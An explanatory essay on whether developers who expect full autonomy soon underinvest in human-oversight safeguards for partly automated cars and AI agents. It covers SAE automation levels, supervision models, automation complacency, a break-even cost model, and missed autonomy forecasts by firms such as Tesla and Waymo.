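# Whether expecting full autonomy soon leads developers to neglect human oversight in the meantime

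## Partly automated systems and the people who supervise them

A partly automated system does some or most of a task while a person, its supervisor, stands by to notice and correct its errors. Cars that steer themselves on the highway work this way, as do many AI agents, which are AI systems that use software tools to carry out multi-step tasks. Some developers of these cars and agents believe that their products will soon need no supervisor. This belief may lead them to neglect the supervisor's equipment in the meantime, because they have less reason to build good equipment for a role they expect to eliminate soon.

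Suppose a driver is on a highway at dusk in a car that has kept its lane and distance for weeks without a mistake. A truck has stopped ahead, but the car's software does not recognize it, and nothing on the dashboard changes. The driver can prevent a crash only by watching the road at that moment, realizing within a second or two that the car is not slowing, and braking. Or suppose an office worker has asked an AI agent to tidy up a customer database. The agent has completed forty harmless steps, and the next will delete records from the live copy that the business runs on. The records survive if the software pauses for approval and the worker reads the request rather than just clicking yes.

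### The levels of driving automation

The usual terms for automation in cars come from *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), a standard from SAE International, an association of engineers. It sorts driving features into six levels by how they divide the work between person and machine.

| Level | SAE name | Who steers and controls speed | Who watches the road | Who takes over when the system cannot go on |
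|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No driving automation | Driver | Driver | Driver |
| 1 | Driver assistance | System does one, driver the other | Driver | Driver |
| 2 | Partial driving automation | System | Driver | Driver |
| 3 | Conditional driving automation | System | System | A person, when the system asks |
| 4 | High driving automation | System | System | System, within set limits |
| 5 | Full driving automation | System | System | System, wherever a typical driver could drive |

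An automation level applies to the feature in use rather than to the whole car, so the same car can run a Level 2 feature on the highway and a Level 4 feature in a parking garage.

At Level 2, or partial automation, the car steers and controls its speed, but the driver must watch the road at all times. Under SAE International's standard, this is because a Level 2 feature cannot recognize or respond to some events, and the driver has to handle those. The driver also decides when it is sensible to switch the feature on, and must take over at once when something goes wrong, with or without a warning. The stopped truck is an event of the kind the feature can miss. The car has not malfunctioned in that case, because the standard does not count a passing lapse as a system failure if it comes from the built-in limits of a Level 1 or 2 feature.

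Level 3, or conditional automation, lets the person look away from the road. The car drives itself under set conditions, such as slow traffic on a highway, and issues a "request to intervene" when those conditions are about to end. It then keeps driving for at least several seconds while the person gets ready. The standard calls the person's ability to notice the request "receptivity" and compares it to noticing a fire alarm without having been watching it. The person must also react to an obvious mechanical failure, such as a burst tire, even without a request. Some Level 3 cars can stop in their lane if the person doesn't respond, but Level 3 does not guarantee that the car can reach safety on its own in every case.

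A Level 4 system is designed to handle its own failures within its limits by bringing the car to a "minimal risk condition," such as a stop on the shoulder with the hazard lights on. Everyone aboard is a passenger and may sleep. Božović (2026) gives Waymo's driverless taxis as a current example in *If Waymo cars are Level 4 automation*. People can still help a Level 4 car remotely, for example by telling it that the object blocking its lane is an empty bag. But if a remote person sometimes has to take over the driving when the system cannot go on, the feature is Level 3.

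A driving feature's limits matter as much as its level of automation. SAE International calls these limits the operational design domain, meaning the roads, speeds, weather and hours for which the developer built the feature. Airport shuttles on enclosed tracks have run at Level 4 for decades, but a Level 3 feature for open roads in bad weather is much harder to build. Only Level 5 has no such limits, except in conditions that would also stop a human driver, such as a white-out snowstorm.

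Full autonomy, as a goal for developers, means that a system can operate in a stated setting without anyone having to watch it or take over. A Level 4 car meets this definition inside its domain, although the SAE standard avoids the word "autonomous" as too ambiguous and uses "full driving automation" only for Level 5. The interim is the period when a system is in use but still depends on a supervisor. Each deployment has its own interim, so a company can have completed it in one city while still being in it in another.

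### Why a test car needs its safety driver

A car's automation level is a poor guide to how much supervision the car needs. The developer assigns the level according to what it intends the finished feature to do, and SAE International says that no set of tests can conclusively verify the level. A feature meant for Level 4 therefore counts as Level 4 even in a prototype taxi that still needs a safety driver at the wheel to intervene.

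In practice, that person does the work of a Level 2 driver and more. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents, lists what the ride-hailing company Uber required of its test operators in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). They had to monitor both the road and the automation, hold their hands just above the wheel and a foot above the brake, note unusual events on a screen, and take control in an emergency. Uber was developing the car for Level 4, but its safety still depended on a person noticing a problem in time, as in the scene with the truck.

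Test operators and Level 2 drivers both supervise cars that are not yet fully autonomous, but their jobs also differ. A company can train, schedule and observe test operators because they are its employees, whereas Level 2 drivers are customers. However, developers expect a system under test to make errors, since the purpose of the test is to find them.

### In the loop and on the loop

No equivalent of the SAE scale is in general use for AI agents, but people who deploy them often borrow a distinction between a human "in the loop" and a human "on the loop." Security Boulevard's *Flight Simulators for AI Agents Practicing the Human in the Loop* (2025) defines the first as an arrangement in which the system pauses until a person authorizes the action. In the second, the system acts while a person watches and can step in.

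If the supervisor does nothing, an agent that needs approval waits, which causes delay, while an agent with a supervisor on the loop continues, along with any error it is making. However, requiring approval does not protect against a supervisor who approves without reading.

A Level 2 driver is on the loop, watching the car rather than approving each action, since nobody could approve every movement of the wheel. The person in a Level 3 car doesn't fit well into either category, in the loop or on it, because they don't have to approve actions or watch the car, only take over when alerted. An AI agent can switch between the two kinds of supervision within a single task, for instance by reading files freely but asking before it deletes any.

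Writers on agents differ slightly on when the person on the loop intervenes. Security Boulevard describes intervention after the fact and recommends it where speed matters and mistakes are reversible. AvePoint's *When Does an AI Agent Need a Human in the Loop?*, from a software vendor, has the person intervene during the action or shortly after it. In a car, only intervention during the action is useful. With an agent, a later intervention can be enough if the action can be undone, but records deleted without a backup can't be restored.

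### Kinds of interim safeguard

An interim safeguard is equipment, staffing or a procedure that helps a person supervise a system before it becomes fully autonomous. Some help the supervisor stay attentive, some reduce the number of errors the supervisor has to catch, and others limit the damage when the supervisor misses one.

Attention monitoring checks whether the person is doing the job. In a car, the driver monitoring system does this with sensors and alerts. SAE International describes this monitoring mainly as a countermeasure to misuse, including over-reliance, and considers it useful chiefly at Levels 2 and 3. At Level 4, the car can reach safety without anyone's attention. Monitoring does little unless a lapse in attention has a consequence. In one design that the NTSB describes, a camera detects that a test operator has looked away from the road for several seconds, and the system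 immediately alerts the operator and sends a report to a superior. Some Level 2 cars brake to a stop if the driver gives no sign of still supervising.

Alerts can also report a problem with the machine or the road, such as a failed sensor or an obstacle ahead, or signal that the driver needs to take over. They save the driver from having to find the problem unaided, but only if the system detects it. A car that does not recognize a stopped truck may give no warning.

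Limits on where a system works keep it out of situations that it handles badly. SAE International's definitions require Level 3 and 4 driving features to run only within such limits. The Level 2 definition leaves the driver to judge where to use the feature, so a developer who enforces a limit on a Level 2 feature is adding a safeguard that the definition doesn't require. Restricting an AI agent's permissions serves the same purpose. For example, an agent that can only read a database cannot delete anything from it.

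With two operators in a test car, one can watch the road while the other records what the system does, so neither has to look away from their own task. The NTSB adds that the second person may spot a hazard the first has missed, and that their presence reminds the first of their job.

Independent emergency braking slows or stops the car when a collision is imminent, regardless of the main driving system's output. SAE International excludes it from its levels of driving automation because it acts only for a moment and does not change the driver's role. The NTSB considers it a layer of redundancy for when both the automation and the person have failed. It can provide this backup only if the developer leaves it switched on and its sensors work alongside those of the main system.

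Approval prompts keep a person in the loop by making the agent stop and ask before certain kinds of action. *Agent Human-in-the-Loop (HITL) Architectures* (Walker, 2026) describes a pattern in which the person can approve, reject, change or redirect the action. Someone has to choose which actions trigger a prompt. Dangerous actions go through unseen if too few do, and the person may stop reading the prompts if there are too many.

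Logs record what the system did, so that a person can reconstruct an error and find others like it, but they help only if someone reads them. The NTSB says that regular review of video of test operators can catch phone use, show whether hands are where they should be, and give supervisors material for coaching. Undo reverses an action that has already taken effect, for example by restoring a database from a copy. It gives the person on the loop more time to notice an error, but it isn't possible in a moving car or for an email that has already reached a customer.

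### Automation complacency and the ironies of automation

Several of these safeguards address automation complacency, a known weakness in supervisors. People who have come to rely on a system that rarely fails monitor it less well. The NTSB quotes a NASA definition that refers to "self-satisfaction," which suggests a character flaw, but it also defines complacency as paying too little attention to the automation, typically because the automation so seldom fails. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, add that complacency occurs when other tasks compete for the same attention. If the problem is one of attention, complacency gets worse as the system becomes more reliable, and telling people to be careful will do little to prevent it.

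The classic argument about the supervisor's position comes from the psychologist Bainbridge (1983), whose *Ironies of Automation* is about industrial plants and, for some examples, aircraft cockpits. The paper begins with designers who regard human operators as unreliable and so try to eliminate them from the system. The operators are left with whatever the designers could not work out how to automate, an arbitrary collection of tasks to which nobody may have given much thought. Typically they have to monitor the automation and take over when it fails.

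Skill fades without use, so even an experienced operator may be out of practice after months of watching a machine. Operators have to take over when something has gone wrong and the situation probably calls for unusual actions, so Bainbridge concluded that they then need to be more skilled than average. They also need to know what the process is doing at that moment. Operators who ran a plant by hand would come in 15 to 30 minutes early to get a feel for its state, but someone who has to step in suddenly must act on minimal information.

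Bainbridge thought monitoring was close to impossible, even though it looks like the easier half of the job. People cannot keep watching a display on which almost nothing happens, a limit psychologists had already measured. They also cannot check the computer's decisions as it makes them, because the designer installed it to decide faster and weigh more factors than a person can. At most they can judge whether the results seem acceptable. Automatic control can even hide a developing fault by compensating for it until the fault is beyond control.

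The supervisor of a better automated system may need more support. Bainbridge called it perhaps the final irony that the most successful automation, which rarely needs a person to intervene, may require the greatest investment in training. The performance of the first automated plants was a poor guide to how later ones would run, because former manual operators were supervising them and the next generation would not have those skills.

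Bainbridge proposed remedies rather than arguing against automation. Operators could run the process by hand for a short period in each shift, or practice on simulators. Alarms could detect rare faults, but someone would have to notice when an alarm failed, and many red lights flashing at once confuse people. She also argued that machines should fail in obvious ways. If a failure leaves only seconds to react, the response must be automatic, and if no reliable automatic response exists and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, the plant should not be built.

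Bainbridge's argument applies unevenly to cars and AI agents. Most drivers still do part of each trip by hand, which maintains their skills better than working in a control room would, but a driver may have only seconds to take over, where a plant operator had minutes. *AI and the ironies of automation*, an essay on a software blog, applies the argument to people who monitor AI agents doing office work. An approval prompt removes most of the time pressure there, because the agent waits. Checking the work is still difficult, and it gets harder as the agent gets faster. A person who spends five minutes reviewing what an agent did across a hundred files is judging whether the result looks acceptable.

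## The claim as an argument, and the arithmetic behind it

Bainbridge argued that a system which rarely fails may need more spending on its operators. A developer who expects to remove the operator soon has a reason to spend less. Harm follows from that expectation only if four premises are true:

1. The developer expects full autonomy soon.
2. This expectation lowers its investment in interim safeguards.
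3. The interim lasts longer than the developer expected.
4. Supervisors without those safeguards fail in ways that the safeguards would have prevented.

If premise 1 is false, the developer may still have neglected its safeguards, but not because it expected to do without them soon. The relevant forecast is the one managers used when they assigned engineers and money. Public forecasts are weak evidence of it, since a company can announce a date to attract customers or investors without planning around it.

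If premise 2 is false, the developer's optimism had no effect on its safeguards. A company might expect driverless operation within a year and still put two people in every test car because its insurer requires it. Or it might spend too little on safeguards for reasons unrelated to its forecast.

If premise 3 is false, the developer made a correct forecast, and its supervisors went without support only for as long as planned. Someone could still have been hurt in that time, but a mistaken forecast would not have been the cause.

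If premise 4 is false, the missing safeguards made no difference. The supervisors may have coped without them, or failed in ways that no alert or second operator could have prevented, as when a pedestrian steps out too close for anyone to brake in time.

### What counts as neglect

A developer neglects a safeguard when it provides less than its current system needs, given the errors that system makes now, even if the developer hopes to release a better version next year. The system needs a safeguard if the evidence available when the developer decides suggests that the harm prevented would outweigh the cost over the time the system is likely to depend on a supervisor.

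On this definition, a missing safeguard does not prove neglect. A developer may have considered a camera that tracks the driver's eyes, concluded from trials that it would prevent few crashes, and left it out. That decision is not neglect by definition, and a critic would have to show that the system needed the camera. But deliberation does not excuse a developer whose forecast contradicted its own record.

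Neglect also differs from bad luck. A developer with good grounds for a six-month forecast can still be wrong, and someone the safeguard would have protected may be injured. That is a serious mistake, but it isn't neglect if the forecast was sound when the developer made it. After several missed forecasts, another would be hard to defend on the same grounds.

### Why people put off buying what already exists

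Premise 2 resembles the economist Nathan Rosenberg's argument in *On technological expectations* (1976, reprinted 1983) that firms decide whether to adopt an innovation partly by what they expect to come after it. He thought other economists had neglected this when they tried to explain why new technology spreads slowly. A firm that looks irrational to an observer who assumes technology will stay the same may be acting sensibly given the changes it expects.

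Buyers usually delay because they expect new technology to become obsolete. A factory that buys a machine today loses much of the machine's value if a better one appears next year. David argues in *Technology Diffusion, Public Policy, and Industrial Competitiveness* that a policy meant to speed up innovation can, paradoxically, slow the adoption of new technology, because buyers expect their purchases to go out of date sooner.

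The delays can be long. Hoppe (2002), in *The Timing of New Technology Adoption*, gives the example of the basic oxygen furnace, a major steelmaking advance from 1949. The first major US producer adopted it in 1964, and it accounted for only 12.2% of US steel capacity by 1968, though it reached 80% by 1980. In one model in Hoppe's survey, such lags occur because firms wait until a new technology has improved enough. The survey also covers other causes of delay, including uncertainty about profits and the behavior of rivals, so the steel case alone does not establish Rosenberg's point. Weiss (1994), in *The Effects of Expectations on Technology Adoption*, tested Rosenberg's argument more directly, using a model of firms that expect improvements, and found evidence for it.

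Rosenberg's buyer, such as a steel producer, keeps using its old furnace while it waits and bears most of the cost of waiting itself. But a developer that puts off a safeguard for a new, partly automated system is already running that system, and drivers, pedestrians or customers bear much of the risk.

Climate policy is a closer parallel. Future machines or forests that remove carbon dioxide from the air would make some of today's emission cuts unnecessary, much as full autonomy would do for driver monitoring. Markusson and colleagues argue in *Beyond doing both* that expecting carbon removal can be enough to delay emission cuts, even before anyone has invested much in it. If the removal never arrives, people who had no part in the decision bear the consequences of the delay.

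### The break-even calculation

Whether a safeguard is worth building depends on how long people will use it. A simple calculation needs five quantities, and the values here are hypothetical.

| Symbol | Meaning | Illustrative value |
|---|---|---|
| C | Cost of building the safeguard | $12 million |
| c | Cost of running it for a month | $0.2 million |
| r | Harms per month without it | 0.1, or one every ten months |
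| H | Cost of each harm | $20 million |
| e | Share of harms that it prevents | 0.6 |

Let T be the length of the interim in months. Without the safeguard, the expected cost of harm is rHT. With it, the developer pays C + cT, and the remaining harms cost r(1 − e)HT. Subtracting the second total from the first gives the net benefit of building:

(reH − c)T − C

The safeguard pays for itself if this is above zero, which requires T to exceed C/(reH − c). It never pays for itself if reH, the monthly value of the harms it prevents, is no greater than its monthly running cost, c.

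With the values in the table, the safeguard prevents $1.2 million of harm a month and costs $0.2 million a month to run, so it saves $1 million a month and recovers its $12 million build cost in 12 months. A developer that expects a six-month interim would spend $12 million to save $6 million, so it should not build the safeguard. If the interim then lasts 60 months, the safeguard would have saved $60 million, and leaving it out results in a net loss of $48 million. Over those five years the developer can expect six harms, and the safeguard would have prevented 3.6 of them.

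The rate r measures harms, so it depends both on how often the system makes errors and on how often the supervisor misses them. Suppose the system makes one dangerous error a month and the supervisor misses one in ten. If an update halves the errors but the supervisor becomes more complacent and misses one in five, r is still 0.1 harms a month. A developer that looks only at the falling number of errors will underestimate the safeguard's value.

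A developer may be able to use the same safeguard in several deployments. Suppose it launches in three cities in succession and correctly expects a six-month interim in each. Six months of use in one city wouldn't justify the safeguard's $12 million cost, but the three cities together give 18 months of use. If the other values stay the same, the safeguard yields a net gain of $6 million, which a manager who decides city by city would miss.

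### A forecast that never changes

Suppose a firm expects the interim to last another six months. That is less than the 12-month threshold, so it does not build the safeguard. Six months later, its system still needs a supervisor, but the firm again forecasts six months, so it again decides not to build. If it keeps renewing its forecast this way, it never builds the safeguard, however long the interim lasts.

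In a 60-month interim, the firm makes this decision ten times, each time forgoing $6 million in savings over the next half-year. In total it forgoes $60 million and avoids only the one-time $12 million cost of building. It loses the same $48 million as before, but now it has had nine chances to correct its original decision.

Akerlof (1991), in *Procrastination and Obedience*, describes a similar accumulation in people who keep putting things off. Each decision does them little harm, but the losses from a long series can be large. These people are inconsistent over time, whereas the firm applies the same rule at every step and errs only in its forecast. Akerlof's remedy may still help the firm. He thought people committed to a course of action tend to screen out information against it, and he recommended constantly supplying them with contrary information. A developer could do this simply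 by printing its earlier forecasts beside each new one.

A developer that instead lengthened its forecast after each missed date would eventually have a forecast beyond the 12-month threshold, and would then build. *Technological expectations and adoption of improved technology* (Balcer and Lippman, 1984) models a firm that knows what today's technology is worth but not when a better version will arrive. The firm revises its expectations as time passes without an advance, so a technology that was not worth buying at first can become worth buying even though it has not changed.

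The firm could also build the safeguard once the interim has lasted 12 months, which requires no forecast. By then it has lost $12 million that the safeguard would have saved, and it spends another $12 million to build. The total of $24 million is twice the cost of building at the start, and it's the worst result under this rule compared with perfect foresight. In a 60-month interim, the firm recovers $36 million of the $48 million it would otherwise have lost. However, the rule allows a year of preventable harm before anyone acts, which may be hard to justify if the harms are deaths.

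Grant and colleagues (2021) modeled a climate version of the repeated forecast in *Confronting mitigation deterrence in low-carbon scenarios*. In their model of the world's energy system, planners in each decade rely on large-scale carbon removal arriving in the next, but it always stays ten years away, and warming exceeds the target by 0.2 to 0.3 °C. This shows what such planning would lead to, but it is not evidence that governments plan this way.

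McLaren and Markusson, in *The co-evolution of technological promises, modelling, policies and climate change targets*, argue that something similar has happened in climate policy. They trace a series of promised technologies from 1992 to the years after the 2015 Paris agreement, including nuclear power, carbon capture at power stations and, later, carbon removal. In their account, each promise made costly, unpopular measures that people already understood seem less urgent. Carbon capture got little further than research facilities, yet the promise that new fossil-fuel plants would be ready for it helped firms keep building them. This history is an interpretation, and the promises concerned different technologies, whereas the firm in the example repeats a single promise. But McLaren and Markusson also think that people may have made these promises in good faith, with the delay visible only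 in hindsight, and the firm that renews its forecast may also be sincere.

### Uncertain forecasts

Few developers can be certain how long an interim will last. Suppose there is an 80% chance that it lasts six months and a 20% chance that it lasts 60. A manager who plans for the most likely case, six months, will not build. But the mean is 0.8 × 6 + 0.2 × 60, or 16.8 months, which is above the threshold, so building has an expected gain of $4.8 million over never building.

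Each extra month adds the same $1 million to the benefit, so the expected benefit depends only on the mean length of the interim. A long interim adds a lot to that mean even if it is improbable. With these two possible lengths, building pays if the chance of the 60-month case exceeds one in nine.

Grant and colleagues found a similar effect when they made the arrival of carbon removal uncertain in their model. A 20% chance of failure justified cutting 2030 emissions by a further 3 to 17 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide. For comparison, 2030 emissions were 28.6 billion tonnes in one of their stricter scenarios in which removal was certain to be available. The possibility of failure affected their results more than its probability alone would suggest, because making up for lost cuts later is so expensive.

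The mean is enough to decide between building now and never building, but a developer can also wait. Hoppe concludes in a survey that the chance to learn more always gives a firm some incentive to delay. In the 80/20 example, suppose the developer waits six months and builds only if the system still needs a supervisor. It has an 80% chance of spending nothing. Otherwise it builds with 54 months to go and gains $42 million. The expected gain from waiting is therefore $8.4 million, compared with $4.8 million from building at once.

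Waiting is better only if the developer builds the safeguard at month six. If it renews its forecast and waits again, it gains nothing. Waiting also leaves people without the safeguard for the first six months, when it would have prevented 0.36 harms on average. The calculation includes the money value of those harms, but the people at risk might not accept the exchange.

### The time it takes to build

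The calculation so far assumes that the safeguard is available as soon as the developer pays for it. If the safeguard takes b months to build and the system stays in use meanwhile, it protects people for only T − b months, and the threshold rises to b + C/(reH − c). With a build time of six months, the interim must last more than 18 months for the safeguard to recover its cost. The average interim of 16.8 months is too short, so building at once has an expected loss of $1.2 million. If the developer instead waits until month six and starts building only if the system still needs a supervisor, the expected gain is $7.2 million.

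A short forecast does more damage when safeguards take time to build. A developer that expects a six-month interim will reject a safeguard that takes six months to build, even if it costs nothing, because it would be finished just as the need for it ended. When the developer accepts that its forecast was wrong, its supervisors must wait another six months for the safeguard. The developer can shorten this delay by doing some of the work early, such as designing and testing an alert before deciding whether to install it. It can also hold back the release until the safeguard is ready.

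Staffing is different, because a developer can often add people quickly and stop paying them when it no longer needs them. A second operator in a test car costs wages every month but little upfront. If C is close to zero, the safeguard is either worth its monthly cost from the first month or never worth it, so the length of the interim hardly matters. A short horizon can therefore explain why a developer doesn't design a new monitoring system, but it explains much less well why one would remove a second operator whose work is still worth the wages.

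Optimism about the present system could explain both decisions. A developer that expects full autonomy within months probably also believes that its system already makes few dangerous errors. If it estimates r at 0.03 instead of the true 0.1, it will calculate a threshold of 75 months and reject the safeguard even if it correctly forecasts 60 months until full autonomy. Underestimating r can do as much damage as expecting autonomy too soon, and the same enthusiasm may cause both mistakes.

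### When it is right not to build

A developer is right to leave out a safeguard if it has good evidence that the interim will be short, such as a signed date for withdrawing the product, or if errors do little damage. For example, when an AI agent suggests wording for a document, the user can delete a bad suggestion, and an approval prompt for each sentence would take more time than it saved.

If another safeguard already prevents most of the same harms, the share e should include only the additional harms that the new one would prevent. It should also be reduced for any harms that the new safeguard causes. For example, an alarm that sounds too often can teach people to ignore alarms, in which case e may be zero or even negative.

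A hurried developer's best argument is that engineers who build safeguards are not working on full autonomy. Suppose the safeguard in the example delays full autonomy by six months. Each month of the interim costs $1 million even with the safeguard in place, counting both its running cost and the harms it fails to prevent. The delay therefore adds $6 million, and the threshold rises from 12 to 18 months. That could justify leaving out the safeguard in a 15-month interim, but in a 60-month interim, building the safeguard would still save $42 million.

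All these cases assume that the system will be in use with or without the safeguard. If the remaining harm is too great and no safeguard is worth its cost, the developer can delay the release.

### Telling the explanations apart

A developer may neglect a safeguard because it expects a short horizon, but cost, liability, marketing or competition could also lead it to do so whatever it expects. For example, if the law makes a company pay only part of H, its threshold will be longer than one that counts everyone's losses.

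The developer may also honestly believe that the safeguard does not work. With e at 0.1, the safeguard prevents $0.2 million of harm a month, which only equals its running cost, so no interim is long enough to justify it. But this belief can be wrong. Hoppe describes models in which a firm that has to pay for information stops gathering it too early and permanently rejects a profitable technology. A developer that never tests a safeguard could make the same error.

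It is easy to confuse doubting a safeguard with planning to do without it soon. *A Dynamic Product View of Diffusion* (Haggblom, 1996) shows the difference in an experiment that simulated the choice facing a buyer who expects successive generations of a product. Haggblom analyzed what people thought of the product separately from when they would adopt it, and found that people who viewed it favorably might still put off adopting it. Similarly, engineers who praise driver monitoring but never schedule the work probably don't doubt that it is effective.

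Complacency in users explains the harm, but not why a safeguard was missing. A driver may stop watching the road even in a car with good monitoring, whatever its maker expected about autonomy. An investigator who finds that a supervisor was inattentive therefore still has to ask which safeguards were in place and whether a better one would have restored their attention in time.

Four kinds of evidence can help to separate the explanations for a missing safeguard.

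| Evidence | Short expected horizon | Incentives | Honest doubt about the safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated reasons | Staff write that the system will soon not need it | Staff discuss cost, liability, sales or a rival's launch | Staff cite trials or reasons to think it prevents little |
| Timing | Investment falls after the forecast shortens | Investment falls after a budget cut or a rival's move | Investment falls after a disappointing trial |
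| Comparison of firms | Firms with longer horizons build more under the same costs and rules | Firms under the same costs and rules build about the same | Firms that trust the safeguard build it, whatever their horizon |
| Revised forecast | The firm starts to build when it expects a longer interim | Nothing changes until the incentives do | Nothing changes until new evidence about the safeguard appears |

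A company's stated reasons for a decision are most useful when they come from documents written at the time, because after a crash it may prefer to say that it believed in its technology than that it wanted to save money. Timing can mislead when several things change at once, as when a firm shortens its forecast in the same month that it runs short of cash. Comparisons between firms can mislead in a similar way, because a company that expects full autonomy to take longer may also be older, richer or more afraid of lawsuits.

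A revised forecast comes closest to an experiment, since the same firm faces the same decision with a different expectation. But firms often revise their forecasts after an accident or under pressure from a regulator, and either could lead them to add a safeguard anyway. The clearest case would be a firm that pushed back its date for purely technical reasons and then began to build the safeguard. A firm that pushed back its date several times and still built nothing would be evidence against the expectation explanation, unless each new date was too close to justify the cost. The firm with the six-month forecast behaves this way, so an investigator needs to know how far away each new date was, as well as that it changed.

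The causes can also work together. McLaren and Markusson note that promises of future technology appealed to politicians and industry partly because they required no immediate sacrifice. A developer under pressure to save money may likewise come to believe a forecast that makes a safeguard seem unnecessary. If the developer would have built the safeguard under a more realistic forecast, its expectation contributed to the neglect, even though that pressure produced the expectation.

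Researchers on carbon removal have long disputed what evidence would settle such questions. Carton, Hougaard and colleagues (2023) reviewed the debate in *Is Carbon Removal Delaying Emission Reductions?* They found that delay is common in models of future emissions, but that researchers disagree about whether it happens in the real world. Researchers' conclusions depend largely on whether they study individuals or the economic and political structures around them. Carton and colleagues consider the individual approach too narrow because it tends to leave out the wider setting of the promises. When a firm leaves out a safeguard, that setting includes the firm's budgets, sales targets and launch dates, which may have shaped the decision even if no engineer mentioned them.

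## How long the interim lasts compared with what developers expected

The third premise is that the interim lasts longer than the developer expected. Companies rarely publish the forecasts behind their budgets, so testing this premise means relying on their public statements. Several developers of driverless cars named the year in which they expected full autonomy, and those years have now come.

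### Forecasts and outcomes

| Date and developer | Forecast | Situation when the time came |
|---|---|---|
| September 2012, Google | "Ordinary people" riding in self-driving cars within five years | A group of Phoenix-area residents rode in its cars, with safety drivers |
| August 2016, Ford | Cars without steering wheels or pedals in a ride-hailing service in 2021 | Ford's cars still had safety drivers |
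| November 2017, General Motors | Driverless taxis in dense cities, at commercial scale, in 2019 | No public service |
| April 2019, Tesla | A million driverless taxis in 2020 | None |
| January 2025, Tesla | Owners in Texas free to stop watching the road during 2025 | Owners still had to supervise |
| February 2026, Waymo | A million trips a week by the end of 2026 | Just over half a million a week in November |

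Tesla's forecasts were the furthest off. In April 2019, its chief executive, Elon Musk, pledged that a million Tesla robotaxis, or driverless taxis, would be on the road in 2020 (Hetzner, *Elon Musk praises the ‘exponential improvement’ he’s seeing in Tesla’s full self-driving*, 2025). That month he also argued that better software would soon make driver monitoring pointless. By September 2023, he thought the software was "very close" to being safer unsupervised than a human driver (Teslarati, *Elon Musk recaps Tesla FSD neural network at All-In Summit 2023*, 2023). In January 2025, he promised driverless operation in Texas within the year.

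Ford closed its self-driving partner, Argo AI, in 2022 without starting the service it had promised. General Motors' subsidiary Cruise began commercial service in San Francisco in 2022 (Fortune, 2024), three years later than forecast. Google's project, renamed Waymo, opened driverless rides to the public around Phoenix in October 2020, eight years after the forecast that it would take five.

Waymo has already taken the drivers out of its taxis, so its recent forecasts are about growth. Claims Journal's *Waymo Co-CEO Outlines Path to 1 Million Weekly Trips in 2026* (2026) reported that the company was giving about 400,000 paid rides a week when it made the forecast in the table. Weekly rides have since grown by about a quarter, but they needed to more than double to meet the forecast.

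These six forecasts are not a fair sample. People collect the missed dates and forget the ones companies met, and every firm in the table had something to gain from sounding close to success. The table shows that large misses are common among the leading firms, but not how late the average forecast is.

The interim also begins only once the system is in use, so a missed date does not necessarily mean that its length was underestimated. Tesla's taxi service in Austin allows a more direct comparison. It started in June 2025 with a safety monitor in each car. That October, Musk told investors that Tesla expected to do without the monitors in large parts of the city by the end of the year, which would have made the interim about six months long. In August 2026, *Tesla's Robotaxi fleet might finally be driving around Austin unsupervised* (Bonk, 2026) reported that the fleet seemed to be running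 on its own, which would put the interim at about 14 months. The hypothetical safeguard that takes 12 months to pay for itself would have been a waste of money over six months but a small gain over 14.

The interim for customers' cars is much longer. The April 2019 forecast put its end 20 months away, at the end of 2020. By December 2026, 92 months had passed and owners still had to watch the road. Even the predicted 20 months exceeds the 12-month threshold in the example, so a developer who sincerely believed the forecast should still have built that safeguard.

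### Driverless taxis and supervised cars from the same company

On September 3, 2026, Tesla began commercial service in Austin with the Cybercab, a two-seat taxi with no steering wheel or pedals, so nobody aboard can drive it. A passenger can press a button that makes the car pull over when it is safe and calls Tesla's support staff (Xinhua, *Tesla launches driverless Cybercab service in U.S. Austin*, 2026). The US road safety regulator, NHTSA, opened an inquiry the same day into the data behind Tesla's certification of the Cybercab, including how far Tesla relied on a judgment that some federal safety standards do not apply to the car (NHTSA, *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification*, 2026).

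ABC News' *Musk launches steering-wheel-free taxi service* (2026) reported that, at the launch, Tesla had more than 200 taxis running without safety drivers in six cities in Texas and Florida. Three months later, Kothari's *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles* counted more than 1,300 robotaxis in total, but did not separate supervised vehicles from unsupervised ones. Cybercabs were operating in Austin and Dallas and were due to start in Miami on December 10.

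Tesla's customers use a product called Full Self-Driving (Supervised). ABC News reports that Musk hopes eventually to make hundreds of thousands of their cars driverless through a software update. Even at the low end of that range, there are more than a hundred supervised cars for every robotaxi, so the interim has ended for only a small fraction of the Teslas on the road.

Taxis can be ready to run without human supervision before privately owned cars are, because a taxi operator chooses the streets, maintains the cars and can call in the whole fleet when fog is forecast. An owner may drive anywhere, in any weather, with a dirty camera. Federal investigators are looking into crashes in which Teslas using the partially automated software encountered fog or sun glare, including one that killed a pedestrian. Success with the Cybercab in Austin is good evidence about driving there, but weak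 evidence about when an owner in another state can stop watching the road. A manager who took it as a sign that driver monitoring is nearly obsolete would be repeating the mistake of expecting full autonomy too soon, though with better evidence than before.

Waymo sells no cars to the public, so it has no comparable group of customers to supervise. It is also far larger as a taxi service. It operated in 15 US cities in October 2026 (Hong, 2026, *Waymo’s backers valued it at $126 billion*), with a fleet of roughly 4,000 cars (Stumpf, 2026, *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027*). State data show that it provided 1,528,823 driverless rides in California in September (Hubbard, 2026, *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*). People who predicted ten years ago that driverless taxis would never work were further off than Ford or General Motors.

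### When the supervisor has to come back

An interim can also start again. Waymo offered its first public freeway rides in California in November 2025, after years of autonomous freeway driving. In May 2026 its cars drove into freeway construction zones, and the company stopped the rides and filed a software recall covering 3,871 vehicles. Freeway service resumed in late July. On November 5, three Waymos entered a construction closure on US 101 near Burlingame, and the next day another tried to pass highway patrol cars holding back traffic on Interstate 280. Popa (2026), in *California bans Waymo from freeways after work zone incursions*, reports that the state barred the company's driverless cars from freeways on November 11.

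Waymo paused freeway rides everywhere after an incident on US 101, although nothing collided and nobody was hurt, and it now tests on freeways with specialists behind the wheel, according to Nusca (2026), in *What California regulators want from Waymo*. On surface streets the cars still run with nobody behind the wheel, so the same car with the same software is past the interim there but back in it on freeways.

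Waymo's overall safety record did not predict this. Over more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026, its cars had 82% fewer injury-causing crashes than comparable human drivers, and 95% fewer that caused serious injuries or worse. Because these figures are averages over all the cars' driving, they can be excellent even if the cars handle one uncommon situation badly. In a closed lane with workers in it, a rare error could kill several people.

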